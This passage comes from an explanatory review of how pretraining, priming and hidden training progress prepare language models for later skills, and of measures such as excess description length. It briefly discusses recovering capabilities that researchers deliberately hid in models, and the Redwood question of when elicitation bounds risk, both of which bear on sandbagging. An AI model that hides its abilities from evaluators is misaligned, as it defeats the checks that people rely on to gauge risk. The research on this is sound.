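Reinforcement learning calls for a different kind of preparation, because a model that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) asks why one base model (a model fresh from pretraining) improves at reasoning under this kind of training while another stalls. Its answer is that the first already has certain habits:

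- **Verification:** checking a result before relying on it.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** dividing a problem into intermediate steps.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the desired result and working towards the given facts.

The researchers gave these habits to models that lacked them by fine-tuning on a small number of examples, a step they call priming. Reinforcement learning then produced large gains in those models too. Because the researchers added the habits themselves instead of only observing them in better learners, they have good grounds for calling the habits a cause of the improvement.

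Priming also worked with examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers. These examples couldn't teach the model the right answers, so it must have benefited mainly from the habits. This is like teaching P to look up the verb before choosing an ending, using sentences in which the ending is wrong.

The habits fit the definition of a precondition for reinforcement learning, because they help a model find a rewarded answer more often. They might save much less training if the model were given correct solutions to imitate. This case is also less clear-cut than brackets or logic. A base model has already read a great deal of mathematics, so we can't claim that it had no relevant capability when the priming began. The researchers also expect the useful habits to vary with the task. Coding or creative writing may depend on others, such as drawing analogies.

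### What does the first training leave behind?

The first training may help later learning in three main ways. It may build circuits, which are arrangements of parameters that carry out a computation, and which the model later reuses. It may teach component skills that the later task happens to need, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol. Or it may leave the parameters in a state from which any learning goes faster, for instance by giving them a better overall size. This last possibility would make P much less interesting, because its advantage over N would be unrelated to the content of the task, and better random starting values might give the same advantage.

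Several controls test for a general aid by keeping one feature of the preparation and destroying the rest.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings in place of brackets (Hu and colleagues) | The extra training | All structure | Worse than no preparation |
| Imitation bracket strings (Hu and colleagues) | How often single symbols, pairs or triples occur | The bracket rule | Worse than real brackets |
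| Symbols in shuffled order (Jiang and colleagues) | Which symbols occur together | Their order | Benefit gone |
| Parameters shuffled within each layer (Jiang and colleagues) | The sizes of the parameters | Their arrangement | Benefit gone, except part of it on sorting |
| Fresh attention heads forced to focus narrowly (Jiang and colleagues) | The sharpness of attention | What the heads attend to | Far below real preparation |

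Together these make it unlikely that a general aid to learning explains the whole effect. The gains and losses in the tiny networks also count against it, since something that helped all learning would not have made reversed addition so much harder. But Jiang and colleagues shuffled the parameters only in small networks that were then trained on algorithmic tasks, so the evidence for English comes from the random and imitation strings. Imitations that matched triples of symbols worked better than those that matched pairs, which worked better than those that matched single symbols, so simple statistics may account for some of the benefit. The two-stage schedule probably accounts for some too.

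Cheng and colleagues found that logic training left the model with activations that varied along fewer independent directions, and that this compact organisation lasted through all 100 billion tokens of English. It also made the model easier to compress. When they deleted 40% of its parameters, it lost 14.4% of its average accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the unprepared model. A more compact organisation might be a general aid that makes many kinds of later learning easier. But nobody has imposed it without the logic training, as Jiang and colleagues did with sharp attention, so we can't tell whether it produces the benefit or merely accompanies it.

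Component skills explain some results well. Matching brackets and finding the value for a marker both require the model to look back for a particular earlier symbol. However, a component skill may carry over without helping the model learn the larger task. Training on Hu and colleagues' copying language, in which each string is followed by its own copy, made the model better at repeating a list of words from earlier in an English passage, but its overall loss on English was slightly worse than without this preparation. Training on *k*-Shuffle Dyck improved both the repetition and the overall loss.

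The best evidence for circuits comes from transferring small pieces of a network. In Jiang and colleagues' tiny networks with eight attention heads, transferring just the three heads with the narrowest focus kept the full benefit and sometimes exceeded it. The three heads with the broadest focus gave almost no benefit. Fresh heads with an equally narrow focus also failed, so the benefit must depend on what the trained heads attend to. Hu and colleagues' bracket heads provide similar evidence in a larger model that has learned English, but their test shows only that the heads were important after the English training, when they may have been doing a different job.

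Circuits and component skills are compatible explanations, because a network needs some arrangement of parameters to carry out any skill. The practical difference is whether an evaluator could test for the precondition directly. She could have asked the network that learned brackets to complete some before it trained on retrieval, and found that it was good at keeping track of earlier symbols. She would have had no such test for the finding that puzzles Jiang and colleagues most. When the later task was English, they got the best results by keeping only the MLP layers, which reduced the English text needed to 42%, compared with 55% when they kept the whole network. Researchers generally think these layers store facts, but procedural data contain no facts about the world. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for the result.

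### Little information, much saved computation

The first training installs very little information. Hu and colleagues' program for generating *k*-Shuffle Dyck fits in about fifty lines of Python, and in principle those lines already contain everything a model could learn from its output. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about procedural data in general and suggest that developers might one day write the useful structure directly into a model's starting parameters. Yet in the billion-parameter experiment, a model first trained on this program's output needed about half a billion fewer tokens of English.

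The saving makes sense if the unprepared model already had enough information. English text also contains evidence that a reader must keep track of distant words, but a model has to extract it from a mass of vocabulary, spelling and fact. Brackets require the same kind of tracking without that other material. The first training therefore mostly does computation that the English training would otherwise have had to do. The same is partly true of P's verb rule, so counting only the bits P received in advance would badly underestimate its advantage.

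The amount of earlier training is no better as a guide. Two million procedural tokens let Jiang and colleagues use 45% less English text. Cheng and colleagues used more than a thousand times as many, on three of the same kinds of procedure, and their model did slightly worse than the unprepared one on the language tasks. Their bracket condition had about 80 times the number of tokens that worked best in Hu and colleagues' smaller models. Too much bracket training does harm, so both conditions may have had far more than the best amount of training, which would also make logic look better by comparison.

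## Can preconditions form in ordinary training while test scores stay flat?

Hu, Cheng, Jiang and their colleagues put preconditions into models on purpose, but nobody plans them in ordinary training. A model's score on a task can stay at chance for thousands of training steps before it rises. If an evaluator tests three checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and each scores 12.5%, the model may not have changed in any relevant way, or it may have gone from being like N to being like P. Experiments on small networks have measured what changes inside them during such a flat stretch.

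### Finding the bits that matter

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a string of *n* bits, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones among *k* of those bits is even or odd. The network has to discover which *k* bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples.

The task is hard because a learner that picks two of the right bits and one wrong one is correct only half the time, the same as a coin toss, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the three bits, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

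Many kinds of network solved the task, usually after a long period near 50% accuracy and then a rapid rise. Two results suggest that training was not just searching at random during the long period. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. The time a run took also depended mainly on the network's starting parameters, not on which examples it saw.

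Barak and colleagues traced the progress to the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training pushes each parameter. They analysed a single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1. When two of 51 bits matter, their formula gives a push of about 0.056 on each of the two relevant weights and only 0.001 on each of the others. When four bits matter, the push on the relevant weights is 49 times weaker, but still about 16 times as strong as the push on the rest. Each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of these pushes, but over many steps the noise partly cancels out and the signal adds up.

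The researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew while accuracy stayed flat, and it distinguished networks that were learning a parity from networks trained on noise. They also proved that, when the input is long, an idealised network has an error rate of at least 49% for almost all of the training time before it succeeds.

This is a precondition because training is not a random search. The signal accumulates, so the later network needs less further training, which is how P differs from N. If each step were a fresh guess, a network would be no closer to success after 10,000 failed steps than at the start. The later network need not have the capability already. For example, the single neuron in the calculation can't compute a parity with any weights, but its gradient identifies the relevant bits.

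In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), Gopalani and Hu intervened in the process, using a one-layer transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The model must learn to direct its attention to the right two numbers. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from almost nothing to about 0.8, starting during the flat stretch. The model learned the task faster when the researchers multiplied attention to those positions by ten, and much more slowly when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5. The flat stretch disappeared when they took the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network and trained only the remaining parts from scratch, but not when they did the same with the MLP layers.

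In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to compute 16 parities at once. Its loss fell in sudden jumps, each when the network learned which bits one parity depended on. When they biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Finding the bits was therefore the slow part, and computing the parities from them was easy.

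### From memorised sums to a general method

Grokking is a delay between learning the training examples and being able to handle new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

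The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and compares the result with every possible answer. It does this at five frequencies, meaning that the numbers go round the circle at five different rates. The score for an answer *c* is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with one value of *w* for each frequency. Every term is at its largest when *c* is the right answer. At a wrong answer the terms tend to cancel out. Memorised answers have no such regular pattern and are spread over all the frequencies, so filtering the network's output can separate the two methods:

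- **Restricted loss** is the loss that remains after the researchers discard everything except the general method's five frequencies. It is low if the general method works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after they remove only those frequencies. It is low if the network can answer from memory and high if it depends on the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
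|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network changes how it answers the training pairs, but the ordinary loss curves stay flat. Weight decay, a rule that continually shrinks the parameters, seems to drive the change, because the general method works with smaller parameters than memorisation. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

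Late in circuit formation, the general method may be a capability masked by the memorised answers. Restricted loss tests this directly, because it measures how well the network does when everything except the general method is filtered out. The filter itself might supply the skill, as the choice of connections did in the random network that classified photographs. It does give a strong hint about the task, since Nanda and colleagues took its five frequencies from the finished network and it keeps only terms that depend on *a* + *b*. But the same filter left the loss high throughout memorisation, so it can't produce the skill by itself.

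Early in circuit formation, the network has only the beginnings of the general method, which is a precondition. By the end, it has a largely working method that the memorised answers outweigh, which is much closer to a masked capability. Test scores stay flat throughout. No sharp boundary separates the two cases, because restricted loss falls gradually and is still falling during cleanup. Handfield and Bird would object to calling the capability "masked" even at the end, because the obstacle is inside the network and no prompt can remove it.

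Removing a rival method doesn't always uncover a better one. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), researchers switched off 16 attention heads associated with copying in models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Accuracy on combinations the models had seen fell from 66% to 26% in one case and from 81% to 56% in another. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%, so copying had been masking very little ability to handle new combinations.

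Later work on grokking supports the idea of two competing methods. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this idea correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay by starting a network with the embeddings of a smaller, weaker one. But the weaker network could already do the task to some extent, so the transfer may have supplied part of the skill as well as preparation for it.

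Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times, but a language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a delay like the one in grokking in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad", and counted the model as right if it gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They then separated the pairs by whether their key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

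On five of the six kinds of grammar tested, the models reached 80% on the familiar phrases first, typically a few hundred steps before the others. Attention from the key word to the word that determines its form also increased in a few heads. But these internal changes mostly happened alongside the improvement, not before it. The clearest exception was irregular verbs, where the models' activations separated good sentences from bad ones early.

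*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims to find grokking in larger models. Muckatira and colleagues object that those models were fine-tuned before the tests, so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone. Fine-tuning P before questioning it has the same problem.

### Attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might link nouns to their adjectives, and another might link verbs to their objects. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by checking how often the strongest attention links matched the grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper sentences. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, the set of sentence pairs that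 Muckatira and colleagues also used, where guessing scores 50%.

In every run, the structure appeared in a short burst, and grammatical ability rose sharply soon afterwards. This order alone doesn't prove that the ability depends on the structure. Across runs with different random starting values, models with more of the structure were no more capable.

They therefore changed the training objective, adding either a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words or a reward for it. These are the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps (GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model):

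| Syntactic attention structure | Loss on missing words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Constant suppression reduced grammatical accuracy by seven points and prevented the usual sharp rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong, because an accuracy of 67% is still well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also worsened the loss and the GLUE score, so general damage may explain part of the drop in grammatical accuracy. Because the penalty stayed on until the end of training, we can't tell whether the model needed the structure to learn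 grammar or only to use it.

Encouraging the structure lowered the loss early in training, but the final model was no better at grammar and much worse at everything else, so too much of a useful precondition can apparently harm a model.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure only briefly, it then appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. They suggest that suppression lets the model learn a different strategy, which starts to take hold at about 6,000 steps. If they kept suppressing the structure well past that point, the sudden increase in structure never happened, even after they lifted the penalty. As with the tiny networks that struggled with addition after learning brackets, what the model learned first interfered with later learning.

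Baherwani and colleagues looked for a similar dependence in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size from ten random starting points. For tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer. They then took the checkpoint just before it, which had failed the task, and copied in the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the successful one. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints.

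They describe the result as eliciting the capability, but the copied patterns came from the later model's processing of the same question, so they gave the earlier model information about where to look. In the terms used here, the patterns supplied a missing part. The experiment does show that the other parts were already in place, which makes the earlier checkpoint a good example of P.

### Could a coarse score hide steady improvement?

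A score can also stay flat because it is too crude to show an improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they found that sharp jumps in measures such as exact match became smooth curves when they used a continuous measure.

Suppose a model gets credit for a page only if all twenty case endings on it are correct, and its accuracy on single endings rises steadily. At 50% accuracy, it gets about one page in a million right. At 80% it gets 1% of pages right, at 90% it gets 12%, and at 99% it gets 82%. The page score looks flat and then jumps, although the model was learning the capability itself all along, not just a precondition for it.

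A finer measure, such as loss or the probability of the right answer, can show whether performance was really flat. In sparse parities and modular addition, the loss stayed flat along with the accuracy. Chen and colleagues found the same bursts with continuous measures. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models, the probability of the right word stayed very low until it jumped.

Similar evidence exists for broader tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on MMLU and a similar exam, using the probability of the right choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, show jumps that the choice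 of measure doesn't explain.

Averages can also make sudden changes look smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) broke smooth loss curves into components and found abrupt changes associated with particular grammatical constructions. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), one behaviour of a Pythia model got worse and then recovered while the model's overall loss kept falling. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks of the same size often split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, depending on their random starting points. Comparing one network of each size can therefore make progress look sudden or steady, depending on which networks the researchers happened to train.

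### When does an internal change count as a precondition?

Many things change inside a network before a capability appears, and some of them are unrelated to it. Calling a change a precondition is justified if it comes before the capability, if blocking it delays the capability, and if inducing it makes the capability appear sooner.

Each condition is weak evidence on its own. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that researchers can read information from a model's activations long before editing those activations affects its behaviour, and that at most model sizes and stages of training the edits have no effect. Blocking a change may damage the network, as the penalty on BERT partly did, and inducing a change may supply some of the capability itself.

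| Study | Comes first | Blocking it delays the capability | Inducing it speeds the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, parities | Yes | – | – |
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | Yes | Only indirectly, by removing weight decay | – |
| Chen and colleagues, grammar in BERT | Yes | Yes, but with wider damage | Lower loss early on, no gain in final grammar |
| Gopalani and Hu, sums of neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
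| Xu and colleagues, grokking | – | – | Yes |
| Baherwani and colleagues, parities and Pythia | No, it coincides with the jump | – | Yes |
| Muckatira and colleagues, grammar in pretraining | Mostly at the same time | – | – |

(A dash means that the experiments described here didn't test the condition.)

Only Gopalani and Hu clearly meet all three conditions, using a one-layer network on a task whose ideal attention pattern they knew in advance. For parities, the mathematics partly makes up for the missing interventions because it shows why the accumulating signal leads to success. For modular addition, the missing experiment would block or install the rotation method itself. Removing weight decay is a poor substitute because it affects every parameter.

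### From small networks to large ones

These experiments prove that preparation can build up while test scores stay flat, but they are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in large models. Nanda and colleagues caution that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. Gopalani and Hu did find two of their results, a tendency to repeat words and activations that were too alike, in the early training of larger language models. But these are symptoms of the flat stretch and don't show that a precondition was forming.

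Researchers can run some of the missing experiments on bigger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying throughout the training of models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to study which other ways of learning from a prompt still developed.

Knowing what to measure is a harder problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they knew which five frequencies the network would end up using, and even then their measures could not predict when the score would rise. An evaluator whose model still lacks a skill has no finished mechanism to study. She could study another model that has learned the skill, but she would have to assume that both models learn it the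 same way.

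## Does the amount of training needed tell the two cases apart?

An evaluator who doesn't know which internal mechanism to look for can still train the model and measure how much training a skill takes. Many researchers use a rule of thumb: if a little training produces the skill, the model already had it, and if it takes a lot, the training taught it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) applies this rule to a model that matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. It argues that the most natural explanation is that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained parameters.

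Researchers measure "a little training" in different ways. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that some count training examples, some count the parameters that training has to change, and others point to prompts that produce the skill with no training. These measures are hard to compare, and even the number of examples can mislead, because examples carry different amounts of information. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock their models on MMLU but only about four on written tasks. Counting bits puts both kinds of example on one scale. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries 2 bits for a model that guesses evenly, so 300 answers carry at most about 600 bits. Four 100-token computer programs would carry as much at 1.5 bits per token.

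### Counting what a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues do this with excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data. The evaluator goes through *n* training examples and records the model's loss on each one just before the model learns from it. She can then train on the same examples again as often as she likes, but only the losses from the first pass count. Finally, she measures the finished model's average loss *L* on new questions of the same kind. EDL adds up the differences:

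EDL = (*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓ*ₙ − *L*)

Here *ℓ*₁ is the recorded loss on the first example, *ℓ*₂ the loss on the second, and so on.

We could train L, P and N on 1,000 sentences each from a smaller version of the test language, with 100 nouns instead of a thousand. Suppose all three start with a loss of 3 bits per question and end at 0.1, but get there at different speeds.

| Model | How the loss falls | Calculation | EDL |
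|---|---|---|---|
| L | Drops to 0.1 after two sentences | 2 × 2.9 | 5.8 bits |
| P | Falls steadily over 200 sentences | 200 × 1.45 | About 290 bits |
| N | Falls steadily over all 1,000 sentences | 1,000 × 1.45 | About 1,450 bits |

(During a steady fall from 3 to 0.1, the loss is on average 1.45 bits above its final value.)

P's figure is about right. The classes of 100 nouns contain 300 bits, and a final loss of 0.1 means that P is still missing about a tenth of a bit per noun, or 10 bits in total. N's figure is harder to interpret. N also has to learn the verb rule, but the rule may contain far fewer than the extra 1,160 bits. While N is learning the rule, it assigns low probability to sentences that a quicker learner would have predicted, and EDL counts the extra loss on each of them.

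Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have an identical one, but sending its billions of parameters would take a lot of data. They both have the original model and the same training instructions, and Bob has the training questions without the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that question, and sends it. Bob decodes the answer, and they both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every question. Their copies stay identical, so Bob ends up with Alice's model though she sent only the answers.

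For L, Alice sends 3 bits for each of the first two answers and 0.1 for each of the other 998, a total of 105.8 bits. Encoding the answers to a thousand new questions with Bob's updated model would still take 0.1 bits each, or 100 bits. The difference of 5.8 bits measures how much Alice's message changed his model.

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of this type could achieve instead of the loss that this one did achieve. It equals EDL plus *n* times the gap between the two. If perfect prediction were possible, L's surplus would be 105.8 bits. But the best achievable loss is usually unknown, which is why Donoway and colleagues replaced it. (Equation 20 in their main text, which relates the two measures, seems to contain a misprint, as does equation 22. The appendix derives the correct versions. For equation 22, the expected EDL is *n* times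 the difference between the average loss during the first pass and the final loss.)

A low EDL can mean that the model needed little information or that it failed to learn. If training left P's loss at 3 bits, its EDL would be zero, lower than L's. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the improvement in performance.

### What one answer can teach

Donoway and colleagues test the definition on several simple cases, including one with random labels. Suppose someone rolls an eight-sided die to choose the ending of each sentence. The model's loss is 3 bits on each answer the first time it sees it, and after training its loss is still 3 bits on each new question, so EDL is zero. The model may have memorised all thousand training sentences, but it has learned nothing it can use elsewhere. If memorising made it overconfident and its loss on new questions rose to 3.5 bits, EDL would be −500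 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that expected EDL can't be negative as long as no training step makes the model worse on average across the whole task, so a clearly negative value is a sign that training has damaged the model.

In another case, which they call hypothesis collapse, a learner has *m* possible rules to choose from, and a single example rules out all but one. They use this case to explain why elicitation can need so little data. A model with a latent capability may be in this position, because it already has several ways of responding and training only has to select the one the task calls for.

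Their formal result, Proposition 5.2, has a flaw. Under the proposition, one example adds log₂ *k* bits to EDL, where *k* is the number of possible labels, but improves the learner's predictions by log₂ *m* bits, where *m* is the number of rules. An example that adds little to EDL could then improve predictions a lot. But the proposition requires that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are divided equally among the labels. Both conditions can hold only if there are as many rules as labels, which makes the two quantities equal.

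The idea still holds without the difference. If L had 64 ways of responding and each answer ruled out seven-eighths of those remaining, two answers would leave only one way. The two answers would take 6 bits, which is close to L's figure in the table.

Donoway and colleagues also say that a yes-or-no label can give a learner much more than one bit of information about which rule is right. That is true of a surprising label. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes", seeing "yes" identifies the rule and gives the learner 10 bits. But the learner will see "no" almost every time, and on average a yes-or-no label can't carry more than one bit. So when a few short answers unlock a skill, there must have been little uncertainty left about which rule was right.

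Learning the answer format can distort the measurement. Suppose the test answers come in a fixed sentence to which all three models initially assign low probability, so the wording adds 20 bits to each model's figure on each of the first two examples before the model learns it. The extra 40 bits are a small proportion of P's and N's figures, but L's rises from 5.8 to 45.8, although its knowledge of the nouns is the same as before. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format separately first.

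EDL also gives little weight to rare questions. If a model learns something that lowers its loss by 2.9 bits on 1% of questions, its average loss falls by only 0.029 bits. An evaluator worried about a skill that matters in a few unusual situations could see a very low EDL even though the training taught that skill, so she would have to measure those situations separately.

### How little training can be enough?

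*Bits That Count* (2026) reports EDL measurements for several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

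This is apparently the companion study whose results Donoway and colleagues describe in advance, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In its most useful experiment, the researchers changed what the models knew by teaching them a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, before training them on the target task. The earlier teaching reduced the information the models needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should.

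The experiment is good evidence that the rule of thumb works in clear cases. The models that had learned multiplication already had the central skill, like L, and the others lacked it, like N. The harder test would use models like P. The preparation that Jiang and colleagues gave their models saved much less, reducing the English text needed by a factor of about 2.4 at best. The comparison is rough, because they measured tokens rather than bits and used quite different tasks, but it suggests that a hundredfold saving is more likely to come from an existing skill than from preparation of that kind.

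Donoway and colleagues also propose looking at how EDL changes with the size of the training set. The evaluator returns to the original model each time and trains it on a larger set. If P learns a noun's class from one sentence, these are the average numbers of bits absorbed per sentence:

| Training sentences | L | P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 180 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.29 |

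L learns all it needs from the first two sentences, so every further sentence lowers its average. P's average rises at first. After ten sentences it has learned about a tenth of the nouns, so most new questions are as hard as before. The average peaks at about 1.8 sentences per noun, then falls as the sentences start to repeat nouns P has already learned. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall to indicate elicitation and an initial rise to indicate teaching.

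Other researchers restrict the number of parameters that training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the choice contains no information about the task, unlike Ramanujan and colleagues' choice of connections. Anything the model learned must therefore be in the new values of those few parameters.

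But a hundred 16-bit parameters can hold 1,600 bits, more than five times what P needs for its nouns. Training rarely uses all of that capacity. Donoway and colleagues report that small updates started to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the training elicited a skill, and at more than 1 bit when it taught one. They leave open why the thresholds lie there.

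The smallest update so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to improve a seven-billion-parameter model at school mathematics, training only 13 numbers, each of which changes many of the model's parameters together in a fixed random pattern. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of word problems. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, so apart from what the researchers' choice of settings contributed, the training can't have put more than 208 bits into the model, which is too little to hold the classes of 100 nouns, let alone a mathematics textbook.

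How much the model improved is less clear. Morris and colleagues give its starting score on GSM8K as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table, which lists 76.0% for a smaller model. If the table is right, the gain was about 3 points, not 15. The result on harder problems is more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six harder tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of that improvement.

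An update of at most 208 bits can't teach the model many facts, but it could teach it a rule. "Check each step before going on" is a short instruction that might help with thousands of problems. The model must already be able to follow the instruction, but it may never have combined the necessary skills in that way. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed smaller updates than Llama models at every scale, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

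Larger models often need less training too. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, made a model with 32 billion parameters reason much better. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The larger model still improved substantially when the researchers trained only 0.03% as many parameters, so its advantage was not just having more room to store the lessons.

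The study suggests that reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger model. Alternatively, larger models may be better prepared and learn more from each example, which would make the 32-billion-parameter model more like P than L. The number 29 doesn't settle this, since a single worked solution can run to thousands of words. The smaller models' loss on unseen solutions improved, so they absorbed something from the examples, perhaps the style, but they didn't reason any better. Their EDL on these solutions could well have been positive even though the training had neither taught nor elicited the skill.

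The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the task. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), one image network needed more random directions of change to learn a set with 100 categories than a set with ten, although its size was nearly the same for both. We can therefore judge whether a given number is small only by comparing it with the number needed by a model known to lack the skill.

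### One capability at several prices

When researchers have hidden a capability themselves, they can see how much the training needed to recover it depends on the method. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations to recover hidden answers to science questions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs. Adjusting selected attention heads gave 89%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 16 demonstrations, both methods reached about 92%. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model once on four demonstrations might easily have had a bad run and concluded that the skill was missing or needed a lot of training.

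Morris and colleagues found an even larger difference. When they trained the same 13 numbers, the model reached 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% with worked solutions. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Training on solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. An evaluator who went by the size of the update could therefore call the same skill latent after reinforcement learning and new after training on solutions.

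Their explanation is that a worked solution contains much besides the mathematics, such as its wording and layout, and training on it doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about whether the attempt succeeded. Over many attempts, training reinforces the features that lead to success, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. The updates can be small, but the method needs a lot of computing because the model has to produce all those attempts.

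EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose the evaluator trains P with smaller steps, so that its loss falls over 600 sentences instead of 200. Its EDL rises from 290 bits to 870, even though the finished model has learned the same 100 nouns, whose classes contain only 300 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because some training methods do extract information less efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models. That makes it fair to compare L, P and N, but EDL then describes a model together with a training method, and "information absorbed" is a misleading name for it when the method is slow. The measure also so far covers only training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

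Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives reasons why a capability might be hard to bring out by fine-tuning even when the model already has it. The training may need too many examples. The model might also perform best with strategies that no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human solutions would lead it away from those strategies.

### When cost and presence come apart

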